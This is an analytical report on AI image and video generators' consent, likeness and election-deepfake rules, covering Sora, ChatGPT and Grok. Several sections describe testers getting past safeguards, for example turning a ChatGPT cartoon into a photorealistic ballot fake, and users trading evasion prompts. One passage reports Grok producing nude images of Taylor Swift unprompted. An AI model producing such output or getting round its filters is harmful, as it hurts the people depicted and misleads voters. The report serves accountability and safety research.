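OpenAI had added more protections by March 2026. Users could turn on a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. They could report cameos and direct messages as well as videos, profiles and comments. Blocking someone now also stopped that person from using the cameo of the user who blocked them.

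The content controls protected only people who found them and switched them on, and written instructions could block only the abuses their writer foresaw. Someone who bans political commentary may not think to ban a fake confession to a crime. OpenAI published no figures on how often Sora followed the instructions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* pointed out that the company's March summary contained no external evaluation data.

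### Photos of other people

OpenAI had treated uploaded photos as a separate danger since the first Sora because a photo, unlike a cameo, doesn't require the person to take part. In December 2024, OpenAI called the ability to start a video from a picture of a real person "a vector of potential misuse". It gave the feature to a small group in what it called a likeness pilot, promised "active, in depth monitoring" and excluded pictures of minors. Most paying users couldn't depict people at all, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

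OpenAI intended from the start to relax this limit. In its launch announcement for the first Sora, the company said it planned to offer the feature to more users "as we refine our deepfake mitigations". Artists who tested the model early had told OpenAI they valued the feature as a creative tool.

Sora 2 began with a stricter rule. Axios reported on launch day that the app accepted only photos without people. OpenAI also restricted all video uploads, but it loosened that limit first. eWeek reported that by 31 October, day 31, users could upload a short clip of a pet or an object and turn it into a reusable figure. OpenAI announced this change in its release notes and still excluded real people.

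#### When did the photo ban end?

OpenAI had lifted the ban by 23 March 2026, day 174, when it described the new rule in a safety post. Users could upload pictures of people after attesting that they had the consent of everyone featured and the rights to the picture.

The change may have come earlier. BestHub's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation* reported that eligible users could upload such photos "starting this week". The article is undated, but it places the change after the release of Seedance 2.0, a competing video model from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The ban probably outlasted October, since OpenAI still didn't allow people in uploaded clips at the end of that month. The ban lasted at most 174 days, but its exact length can't be determined.

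BestHub also cites an official OpenAI update that listed the conditions for uploads. If that is accurate, OpenAI announced the change that weakened the safeguard. In its March post, OpenAI described the change less plainly. It introduced the change with the words "As we continue to strengthen Sora's guardrails" and did not mention that it had previously barred such photos. A reader who hadn't seen the launch documents could have taken the whole passage for a list of new protections.

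OpenAI's post promised "even stricter moderation" for pictures of young people, but it also loosened the rules, because such pictures had not been allowed at launch. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) described the post as introducing stricter protections for videos featuring children and teenagers. The first Sora had also rejected pictures of young people, using software that estimated whether a person was under 18. In OpenAI's test, that software missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children. Under the new rule, a similar error could have put a child's photo under the looser limits for adults.

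### A person's consent and an uploader's word

Proper consent to a video requires that the person agreeing is the person depicted and that they have agreed to this use of their likeness. The cameo system checked identity with a recording and let users set permissions. Reality Defender's test exposed a weakness in the identity check, and complaints about offensive speech showed that the permission settings were too crude, but OpenAI could improve both.

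An attestation doesn't verify either fact. Suppose a man uploads a holiday photo of a former partner and ticks the box. OpenAI has no evidence that she agreed, and she may not know that the video exists. To use her cameo, he would have needed her to record one and give him access, and she could have seen his drafts. OpenAI's post doesn't describe notifying people in uploaded photos or giving them a way to view or revoke the videos.

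The consent box still has some uses. It makes an honest user think about whether to ask, gives OpenAI a clear reason to ban someone who lied, and helps the company argue that the uploader is responsible. But when a user lies, the box works only after somebody discovers the lie, and the person best placed to do so may never see the video.

#### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI said it wanted to let people "create videos from photos of family and friends". Cameos could not fully meet that demand, because relatives who have no smartphone or have died can't record one. Most families would see nothing wrong with animating an old wedding picture, and a ban on every photo of a person prevented much harmless use to stop a smaller amount of abuse.

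In exchange, the company also applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and promised to watermark them whenever users shared them. When BestHub tested the feature, only a small fraction of uploads got through. Its article also reports that Sora stylised the faces to avoid exact copies. OpenAI did not mention the stylising in its March post.

Even if these protections made the change fairly safe, they only limited what a video could show and did not let people decide whether a video of them should exist. A strict filter might stop a man from making a violent or sexual video of a woman who left him but still let him make one in which she smiles and waves at him, and she could reasonably object to both.

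OpenAI provided no test results for the new filters. Its Sora 2 system card had reported that the safety software blocked 98.4 percent of unsafe test cases that combined sexual content with someone's likeness. OpenAI measured this while it was still restricting photos of people, so the figure doesn't measure how well the new filters handled uploads from millions of family albums.

Competition may also explain the change. Axios reported that downloads of the app had fallen by 45 percent by January 2026. BestHub described pressure on OpenAI to open the feature or lose the market to Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance later added to its video editor CapCut. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that CapCut had 736 million monthly mobile users. OpenAI had planned since 2024 to widen uploads, so competition may have affected only the timing. The company had made that plan conditional on better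 protection against deepfakes, and outsiders cannot tell whether it met that condition without error rates.

#### What other tools require

Two competitors ask for a recording, as Sora's cameo did. Google asks people to say numbers aloud for Gemini Omni. HeyGen, which makes talking avatars from photos and videos, requires spoken consent and a spoken password. It also employs human moderators.

| Tool and date | What users could submit | Evidence of consent |
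|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Photos and videos of adults, from a small group of users | Policy required permission; OpenAI monitored use |
| Sora 2 app, September 2025 | A cameo, but no photos of people | Recording of the user's face and voice |
| Sora 2 app, by 23 March 2026 | A cameo, or photos of other people | Recording for cameos; attestation for photos |
| Gemini Omni, 2026 | A recording for the user's own digital double | User reads out numbers |
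| HeyGen, 2026 | Photos and videos for an avatar | Spoken consent and password |

Requiring the speaker to say a password or a series of numbers makes it harder to reuse an old recording. It doesn't prove that the speaker is genuine, and Reality Defender's success with Sora is a reason not to assume that these checks are secure, but they do require more than ticking a box.

Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, suggested to Ostrovsky that platforms could verify users' identities with official documents, as banks do. This would make it riskier to falsely claim that the person in a photo had agreed, because the authorities could trace the liar, but it would not show that the person had agreed. Heiding acknowledged that users would lose their anonymity. OpenAI could have asked the people pictured to approve a video through a link, although that would not have worked for the dead or for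 strangers in the background.

### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

The photo rule got only a short test before OpenAI closed Sora. The company announced the closure on 24 March 2026, one day after the safety post, and the app and website became unavailable on 26 April.

Some coverage linked Sora's closure to deepfakes. The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reported that advocacy groups and academics had raised concerns about non-consensual images, and that OpenAI had restricted videos of dead celebrities only after an outcry. These were real problems, but the article does not claim they caused the closure.

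The evidence that OpenAI discontinued Sora for business reasons is much stronger. Spokesperson Kayla Wood told The Verge that the company was discontinuing it "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the research team would continue with work useful for robotics. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that Sora cost about a million dollars a day while its users fell from around a million to 500,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. If Sora still cost that much when it had 500,000 users, OpenAI was spending about $2 a day, or $60 a month, on each user of an app that was initially free.

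Reports of the investigation differ on whether money mattered. Tangermann wrote in *Slopped Out* that OpenAI closed the app because it wanted the computing power for coding and business products based on its next model, not because of the bills or legal risks. The Decoder likewise put most weight on competition from Anthropic in those markets. The two explanations are compatible, because chips used to make videos for a shrinking audience can't serve paying businesses at the same time. Sora also trailed other video generators. Its best version ranked 19th on the testing company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

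Several of these articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. But The Verge and Axios also reported the shortage of computing power within days of the announcement, before the investigation's findings appeared in ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026). OpenAI had also started accepting photos of private people shortly before the closure, which would be unlikely if it was closing the app because of deepfakes.

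Deepfakes may still have contributed indirectly to Sora's closure. The Decoder mentions internal concern that low-quality videos were damaging OpenAI's brand, and the abuse of people's likenesses probably added to the damage. But there is no sign that OpenAI would have kept Sora open if the consent rules had worked perfectly.

ARY News also reported a suspicion that the app was a scheme to collect people's faces. The Wall Street Journal's findings make this an unlikely reason for the closure, but the suspicion is understandable because OpenAI had asked users for a recording of their face and voice and then closed the service within seven months.

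### What could people do about a fake?

Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, complained to Field that things seemed to change only for business reasons and not because of harm. Gregory was not sorry to lose the app, but said that in six months it had "normalized" uncertainty about whether videos were real, and that the consequences would "reverberate even if the app is gone". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished parts of the article, summed up the complaint as a lack of redress.

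This description is fair for people who appeared in videos without their knowledge, who had only the app's reporting tool and first had to find the video. It is too harsh for people with cameos, who could delete videos and revoke access while the app was running. Closing Sora did not remove copies from other sites, and neither the launch safety post nor its March successor offered compensation or help finding those copies.

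The law filled only some of the gaps. *Forgiveness Before Permission* explains that most US states, but not all, recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object when others exploit their likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law, would protect likenesses against unauthorised AI copies. The Take It Down Act, an existing federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request. It would not have helped someone shown fully clothed in a Sora video, saying something they had never said, and its enforcement was due to begin only in May 2026, after the app had closed.

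## What became of the bans on depicting public figures?

A user who wants a fake of a private person usually has to supply a photo, but many generators can draw a president or a film star from the name alone. OpenAI therefore made separate rules for public figures and has changed them repeatedly. From June 2022 to March 2025, it refused to depict any of them. It then let ChatGPT users generate images of adult public figures who had not opted out, but six months later it blocked public figures in Sora 2's videos. By late 2026, its rules for still images depended more on what a picture showed than on who was in it.

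| Date | Product | Rule on public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Blocks political figures only |
| 21 June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Refuses all public figures |
| 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Removes politicians' names from most prompts and refuses the rest |
| 9 December 2024 | First Sora | Removes public figures' names from prompts |
| 25 March 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Allows adults who have not opted out |
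| 30 September 2025 | Sora 2 | Blocks living public figures who have not recorded a cameo |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Treats political deepfakes of real people as violations |
| 20 October 2026 | ChatGPT | Draws scenes of election interference as cartoons |

### From refusal to an opt-out list

DALL·E 3 enforced the ban mostly by rewriting prompts rather than refusing them. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts for photographs and sent them all to three generators every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. DALL·E 3 refused 17 percent of its 7,200 requests. OpenAI's software rewrote the others before generating an image, so that a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for "a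 Caucasian male politician". Only about 1 percent of the rewritten prompts still named a politician, and most of those named JD Vance, whose surname the software treated as a first name.

The study checked the rewritten text and not the faces, so some pictures could still have shown a recognisable politician. The refusals were also inconsistent. When OpenAI refused one version of a prompt, it refused a reworded version only a quarter of the time. Still, the ban had a large effect. OpenAI turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election, according to figures that Greene and colleagues cite.

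OpenAI dropped this approach when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it was "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures" at launch, though public figures could opt out. OpenAI would still try to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and pictures of adults that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content or instructions for illegal activities. It already applied these safeguards to uploaded photos of people, so apart from the opt-out, adult public figures now had about the same protection as private people in those photos.

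OpenAI announced the change on the day it took effect and described the old rule accurately, which it did not do when it relaxed Sora 2's watermark. But Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, reported that OpenAI was rolling the new model out gradually and that ChatGPT did not at first show which model had drawn a picture, so users could not tell which rule applied to them. DALL·E 2 and 3 were not due to be retired until 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), so OpenAI kept models designed around the ban for more than a year after dropping it in ChatGPT.

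### Jang's case for the change

Joanne Jang explained DALL·E 2's limit on sharing faces in 2022. By March 2025, Jang led OpenAI's work on model behaviour and defended the new rule in a blog post. Jang summarised the change as a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to an approach "focused on preventing real-world harm" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*), and argued that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

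The argument is partly that a ban on a whole subject also stops harmless work that the company's staff never thought of, and partly that their guesses about what might offend can themselves be insulting. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* gives Jang's example of earlier filters that blocked requests to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, as though there were something wrong with either. A ban on depicting public figures also requires somebody to decide who counts as one. In a passage quoted by BGR, Jang wrote that OpenAI would not judge who was "important enough" but would let anyone its models could depict "decide for themselves".

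OpenAI's own tests support the point about harmless work. The addendum compares how the system handled thousands of conversations from red-team tests with and without an extra layer, in which the chat model could refuse requests. The extra layer raised the share of safe results from 95.5 to 97.1 percent but lowered the share of legitimate requests that the system accepted from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. OpenAI used it anyway. These figures cover every kind of forbidden content, and a ban on public figures alone could block a larger or smaller share of legitimate requests.

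Deciding who is famous is also difficult. A ban, unlike an opt-out list, needs a line somewhere between a president and a school board candidate, and candidates just below it get no special protection even though a fake could ruin their campaigns.

OpenAI's staff are still arbiters, though. They decide what counts as hateful or erotic, and they chose the default for people who never fill in the form. Most people keep the default, so that choice probably matters more than the list.

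#### Who has to act?

Under the old rule, OpenAI had to recognise public figures and refuse to draw them. Since March 2025, the people depicted have had to find and complete a form to opt out. Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to do so. A senator's staff can handle this for every image generator on the market, but someone who became famous last week because of a news story has no such help and may not know that the form exists. Jang's offer is open to anyone the models can depict, but the obvious way for people to check whether that includes them is to ask a model for fake pictures of themselves.

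The opt-out also fits poorly with the rest of Jang's argument. OpenAI justified the change partly by the value of satire and political speech, but a politician who dislikes being mocked can use the same form as one who fears being impersonated, and opting out blocks satirical cartoons as well as forgeries. A rule that targeted harm would block the forgeries and allow the cartoons, whatever the politician wanted. If the opt-out exists because people should control their own likeness, it's hard to see why they should have to object first, when OpenAI's cameo feature requires people to opt in.

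The best argument for an opt-out is probably that requiring consent in advance would end political satire, since few politicians would agree to be depicted. An opt-out allows satire until the person depicted objects. This compromise is reasonable for heads of government but much less so for people who are only slightly famous.

#### Did competition set the date?

The Decoder suspected there was "likely more to the story" than a change of mind. It pointed to xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on American AI companies to be "less woke". Grok was already permissive in August 2024, when Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) described Grok images that appeared to show Kamala Harris and Donald Trump holding firearms, and others of people stuffing ballot drop boxes.

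OpenAI kept its ban for seven months after that, through an election in which it was refusing thousands of requests a day. A rival with looser rules therefore did not make it drop the ban immediately. But the date it eventually chose was convenient, because the election was over and OpenAI was launching a product it wanted people to talk about. Politicians were also becoming less able to complain. By October 2025 Andrew Cuomo was using AI video of himself in his campaign for mayor of New York, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was posting AI videos that mocked Vance. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) argued that such politicians make it easier for companies to justify a rollback.

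Jang's reasons and the commercial ones both supported the March decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Sora 2 is more informative because it comes close to being a case where the two conflict. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fill a new social app with videos of celebrities, but it blocked those videos.

### Why was video different?

OpenAI introduced Sora 2's ban on depicting public figures 189 days after it dropped the ban for still pictures. When CJR asked about the difference, OpenAI pointed to its earlier statement that "hyperrealistic video and audio raises important concerns around likeness, misuse, and deception." The distinction has some merit, because a still picture can put a politician in the wrong place, but a video with sound can also make them say something in their own voice.

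The reason has weakened as still pictures have improved. OpenAI warned in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes", but the company did not bring back the general ban.

In October 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. Sora depicted nobody without a cameo. ChatGPT showed about half of the fifteen, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and Grok refused no one, though neither produced a recognizable image of the mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani.

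ChatGPT's result is hard to interpret. OpenAI's rule allowed images of any adult public figure who had not opted out, so perhaps half of the fifteen had done so. Or a filter may have blocked some of the protest scenes, or the same requests may have worked on another day. Only someone who knows who has opted out can tell these explanations apart. Outsiders could check the old ban more easily, because any image of a recognisable public figure was a failure.

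Google loosened its rule around the same time. CJR reported that the company did not allow AI images of public figures in 2024, and that Gemini had until recently been among the most restrictive tools in the Tow Center's testing. After a new image release in October 2025, Gemini made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Cuomo. CJR inferred from this behaviour that Google "seems to have shifted its policy" and cited no announcement, which suggests that Google did not announce the change.

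### Historical figures

OpenAI's ban on depicting public figures in Sora 2 did not cover the dead. Users could generate historical figures from a text prompt, even though those figures could not record a cameo. The system card's sentences on public figures and real people did not mention this exception.

Sora users soon made videos that directed racist slurs at Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI paused videos of King in October 2025, within about a month of the launch, after his estate complained. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that the company also had to crack down on videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers.

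OpenAI defended the original rule by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* treated that phrase as playing down the harm. But the interest is real. A teacher might want to show King giving a speech that nobody filmed, and it would be odd if the descendants of every historical figure could veto a film about them.

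But free speech did not require OpenAI to generate videos of King containing slurs. Its rules on hateful content should have blocked them no matter who was depicted. By Jang's reasoning, OpenAI should have built a better filter for abuse. Instead, it stopped users from depicting King at all, the kind of blanket refusal that Jang had criticised in March. This suggests that the company did not trust its filters to distinguish a tribute from an insult, at least not quickly enough to satisfy the estate.

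The remedy also depended on having an estate that could get OpenAI's attention, as King's could. The family of a murder victim who was briefly in the news thirty years ago probably could not get it, and a fake might hurt them more. Well-connected living performers had a similar advantage. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI added protections for celebrities' likenesses after Bryan Cranston went to SAG-AFTRA.

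### Election fakes without famous faces

A ban on depicting public figures can stop only fakes that depict them. In March 2024, while OpenAI's ban was still in force, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts for election disinformation on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced misleading pictures in 41 percent of the 160 runs, and Midjourney did worst, at 65 percent. Only some of the tools were vulnerable to prompts about candidates. The tools as a group did particularly badly on prompts about voting, which call for ballots and anonymous voters rather than public figures. Three of the four had policies against election disinformation, but these did not prevent it.

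Each tool had only one run per prompt, so some of the differences could be luck. But NewsGuard found a similar ranking when it tried 20 false claims about major news on three generators. Grok illustrated 16 of them, Midjourney nine and DALL·E only two. This is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were stricter than its rivals' in the DALL·E period.

In October 2025, NewsGuard tested Sora 2 with 20 claims that had circulated online between 24 September and 10 October. Sora made convincing videos for 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt, and often added an invented newsreader. The subjects included destroyed ballots in Moldova, immigration agents arresting a toddler and a Coca-Cola boycott of the Super Bowl. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian disinformation campaigns, each in under five minutes.

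OpenAI's promised ban on depicting public figures held up fairly well in the same test. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard once got a video of someone who looked like Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but could not repeat the result on 15 and 16 October with several accounts. Its attempts to get videos of Trump and Musk also failed. The same product still illustrated four-fifths of the false stories, because most of them could be shown without a public figure, using only a uniform, a ballot box or a studio desk.

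### Blocks that come and go with a vote

Some companies tighten their rules as an election approaches. Greene and colleagues observed this at Stability AI by sending its hosted generator the same prompts every week. Until late October 2024, the generator blocked almost none of their requests for pictures of politicians. Two weeks before the presidential election, the share it blocked rose about 85-fold in one week, to roughly 64 percent. It blocked 96 percent of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5 percent of those about other politicians. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the vote.

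The researchers saw no clear corresponding change in Stability AI's written policy. The company seems to have added a strong safeguard and removed it about four weeks later without announcing either step. Someone who tested the generator in September and someone who tested it on election day would have correctly reached opposite conclusions about its rules.

A temporary block covers the period just before people vote, when fakes of candidates probably do the most damage, and it restricts satirists less than a permanent one. But campaigns last for months, and a fake made in September can still be circulating in November. The block also did not affect Stability AI's open models. StarryAI, the third generator in the study, ran a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL and accepted all 7,200 requests, including those on the eve of the election.

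OpenAI made its own change in 2026, again two weeks before the vote. Its election policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), had mostly restated its rules for users when it was published in May. On 20 October OpenAI updated the policy to say that ChatGPT would now use a cartoon style for scenes of election interference or scenes that might discourage people from voting. The company wanted to reduce the risk that someone would mistake "an imagined scene" for documentary evidence, while still allowing social commentary. Unlike Stability AI, it announced the change, and it gave no end date.

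This rule comes closer to Jang's ideal than the opt-out list does. It applies to scenes with unknown people, which the ban on public figures didn't cover, and it still allows satire. But it works only if ChatGPT sticks to the cartoon.

Two reporters who tested the rule got different results. CNET's reporter asked for immigration agents at a polling place, received a cartoon and could not get a realistic version. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked for someone secretly throwing away ballots outside a polling place. ChatGPT first drew a cartoon, but Pearl, who had not tried to make such a fake before, got a photorealistic version in the same conversation. It was plausible enough that Pearl added a watermark before publishing it. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, had told CNET that the company wanted to add "another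 layer of friction", which Pearl thought "rather thin". Two attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the rule was not reliable a week before the vote.

### What did tests find during the 2026 midterms?

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, ran the most systematic tests of the midterm season. Its staff examined popular AI models between February and August 2026, and *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) reported that testers could easily get past the election safeguards of the six they tried. The chatbots disputed conspiracy theories about elections when users repeated them. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

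The Center repeated its image tests on six generators in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement only at OpenAI, which had "significantly improved its protections" (quoted in Pearl). Google's Gemini and Meta AI had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little. Because the Center used the same tests both times, the results are good evidence of a real change. They may also show that outside testing works, since OpenAI improved after the Center published its criticism in August, although the company did not give that as its reason.

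Gemini, by contrast, refused Pearl's ballot request outright and produced no cartoon. One refusal doesn't contradict the Brennan Center's finding, because a generator can become less strict overall and still reject a particular prompt.

Less than a week after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new generator produced images advancing false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI's October rule covers election interference and attempts to discourage voting, and an embarrassing fake of a candidate need not involve either. OpenAI could have become much better at blocking fake ballots while still allowing embarrassing fakes of candidates. If so, that reverses its position in 2024, when it protected candidates'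 faces better than the voting process.

#### The rule for OpenAI's newest model

OpenAI released its latest image model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, the day after the midterms. Its users must follow OpenAI's general bans on impersonation, election interference and misleading uses of a person's likeness without consent. OpenAI also still bans large-scale campaign messaging for or against a candidate, including pictures and video.

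For its previous model, Images 2.5, OpenAI described political deepfakes of real people as violations of its policies. It did not define a deepfake, so a realistic but obviously absurd picture of a president might or might not have been a violation. The system card also did not mention the opt-out list of March 2025, so a public figure who signed up then could not learn from the card whether the request still applied.

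The card reports low failure rates on political prompts. The main version of Images 2.5 let through a forbidden image in 0.35 percent of cases, a faster version in 0.71 percent and the older Images 2.0 in 1.06 percent. All the percentages in that category fit a set of 282 prompts, which would mean one, two and three failures respectively. Differences that small could easily be chance, and OpenAI notes that the models did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in how often they showed unsafe images.

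OpenAI's 0.35 percent and NewsGuard's 80 percent probably measure different things, since they can't both describe how the generator treats false pictures of candidates. OpenAI wrote its own prompts and judged the results against its own policy, which may allow some embarrassing pictures of politicians as satire. NewsGuard started with claims it knew to be false and tested whether the generator would illustrate them.

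The gap between the two failure rates matters because people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in 100,000 of those were an attempt at a false picture of a politician, there would be 40,000 attempts a week. About 140 would succeed at OpenAI's failure rate, and 32,000 at NewsGuard's. An independent group could narrow this range by running both sets of prompts on the same model and publishing every picture with the reason for its grade.

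On 4 December 2026, a month after the release of Images 2.6, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders. OpenAI had already listed text rendering among the new risks of its image generator in March 2025. A reader who trusts the newspaper may believe a fake front page even if the leader's photo on it is genuine, and a rule about public figures' likenesses would not block such a page.

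## Did bans on sexual images of real people hold?

Hardly any companies defend sexual images of real people made without their consent, though they disagree about whether a generator should draw a president. OpenAI's policies forbid such sexual images. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Grok's maker, xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), also says explicit images of this kind have no place on X or in Grok. The written rule is rarely disputed, but it is much harder to establish how often generators break it.

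### What does a 98.4 percent blocking rate mean?

In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI reported that its safety software caught 98.40 percent of unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness, and 96.04 percent of those that didn't. OpenAI applied extra nudity filters to videos of real people, which may explain the difference.

To get these figures, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red-team tests, covering everything from nudity to extremism. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which attempts requests instead of refusing them. The company then graded the videos and measured how many of the unsafe ones its software blocked after scanning the frames, captions and speech. The 98.40 percent therefore covers only the last check before a user sees a video, not the filters that would have stopped some requests earlier.

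At that rate, 16 in every 1,000 unsafe videos get through. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.984ⁿ, which is 50 percent after 43 attempts and about 55 percent after 50. For sexual videos without a likeness, the chance after 50 attempts would be about 87 percent.

But attempts are probably not independent, because a filter that misses one video is likely to miss others like it. In an extreme case, if 16 of 1,000 prompts always beat the filter and the other 984 never did, someone who picked one at random and repeated it 50 times would still have only a 1.6 percent chance of success. However, anyone who found one of the 16 could keep using it and share it with others. Virginia's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that Grok users openly traded prompts that got around the limits on sexual images, and that Musk's companies were slow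 to respond. Account bans reduce the risk, since a user whom the company suspends after ten attempts never makes the fiftieth.

The failure rate in everyday use could be lower than 1.6 percent, because ordinary users are less skilled than red-team testers and the earlier filters stop some requests. It could also be higher, because OpenAI used what it learned from red-team tests to tune its filters and doesn't report measuring the result on separate prompts. If it used the same prompts for both, the filters would do better in the test than on new requests from the public.

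The card also shows why a company might be tempted to relax such a filter. In the category for sexual content with a likeness, the software let through 97.6 percent of harmless videos and wrongly blocked the other 2.4 percent. Suppose users make a million videos of people and 1,000 of them are unsafe. At the rates OpenAI reported, the filter would catch 984 unsafe videos and block about 24,000 harmless ones, or about 24 harmless videos for every unsafe one. The real ratio is probably better, because the harmless test videos in this category are likely to resemble banned content more than typical harmless videos do. Still, most complaints about such a filter may come from people who did nothing wrong.

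### Grok's "Spicy" mode

xAI made its looser rules a selling point. It marketed Grok from the outset as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", in a passage that Virginia's lawsuit quotes. In August 2025 the company released Grok Imagine, which made pictures and videos from text prompts for paying users. It had a "Spicy" mode, available to those who turned on adult content in Grok's settings.

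The Verge soon found that Grok Imagine could produce nude images of Taylor Swift even when the prompt didn't mention nudity, according to *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (Hawkinson, 6 August 2025). Swift was a predictable test case for xAI, because deepfakes of her had spread widely on social media in early 2024.

xAI did have one relevant safeguard at launch. It did not offer Spicy mode for photos that users uploaded. Fourteen advocacy groups acknowledged this in a letter asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, but they objected that the tool could still generate nude images resembling specific people, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that signed the letter. The exclusion mainly protected private people, whose faces the model could copy only from a photo. It did nothing for celebrities, whom the model could already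 draw.

An adult mode makes a ban on sexual images of real people harder to enforce. A company that forbids all nudity only has to detect nudity, but one that allows nude pictures of invented adults must also work out whether the person in each picture is real. Software that recognises Taylor Swift has no way to recognise somebody's former colleague. Excluding uploaded photos from the adult mode avoids much of this problem, since photos of people usually show real people.

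### The flood of December 2025

In December 2025, xAI rolled out image generation and editing to all users, according to Virginia's lawsuit. X users could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person with a few words. The August safeguard, which excluded uploaded photos from Spicy mode, may have remained in force, but after about four months it gave little protection because people could use the editing tool to undress someone in a photo.

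The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. These figures may include invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves, because they describe only what the images contained. Estimates of sexualised images over the whole episode run into the millions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

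xAI had very few people working to prevent this. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or roughly 28 million for each member of a team of three.

### What X announced in January

By 6 January 2026, governments around the world were criticising Grok for generating sexualised images (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI first responded by stopping non-paying users from generating or editing images. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, but it did not limit what paying users could request. Virginia says in its lawsuit that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

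X went further on 14 January, after California's attorney general opened an investigation. It said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). DW reported that the rule applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever this was illegal.

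| Date | xAI's or X's rule | What the rule left open |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | No Spicy mode for uploaded photos | Nude images of people the model could draw without a photo |
| December 2025 | Everyone can generate and edit images | Edits of real people's photos |
| Early January 2026 | Only subscribers can make images through the Grok account on X | The same requests from subscribers |
| 14 January 2026 | The Grok account can't edit real people into revealing clothing | Grok's own app and website |
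| 14 January 2026 | No images of people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | Places where they are legal |

The announcement tightened the rules no more than 44 days after xAI opened the editing tool to everyone. But it was narrower than it sounded, because "the Grok account" is the account on X that replies to users in public. The sentence didn't mention the separate app and website where people could also use Grok.

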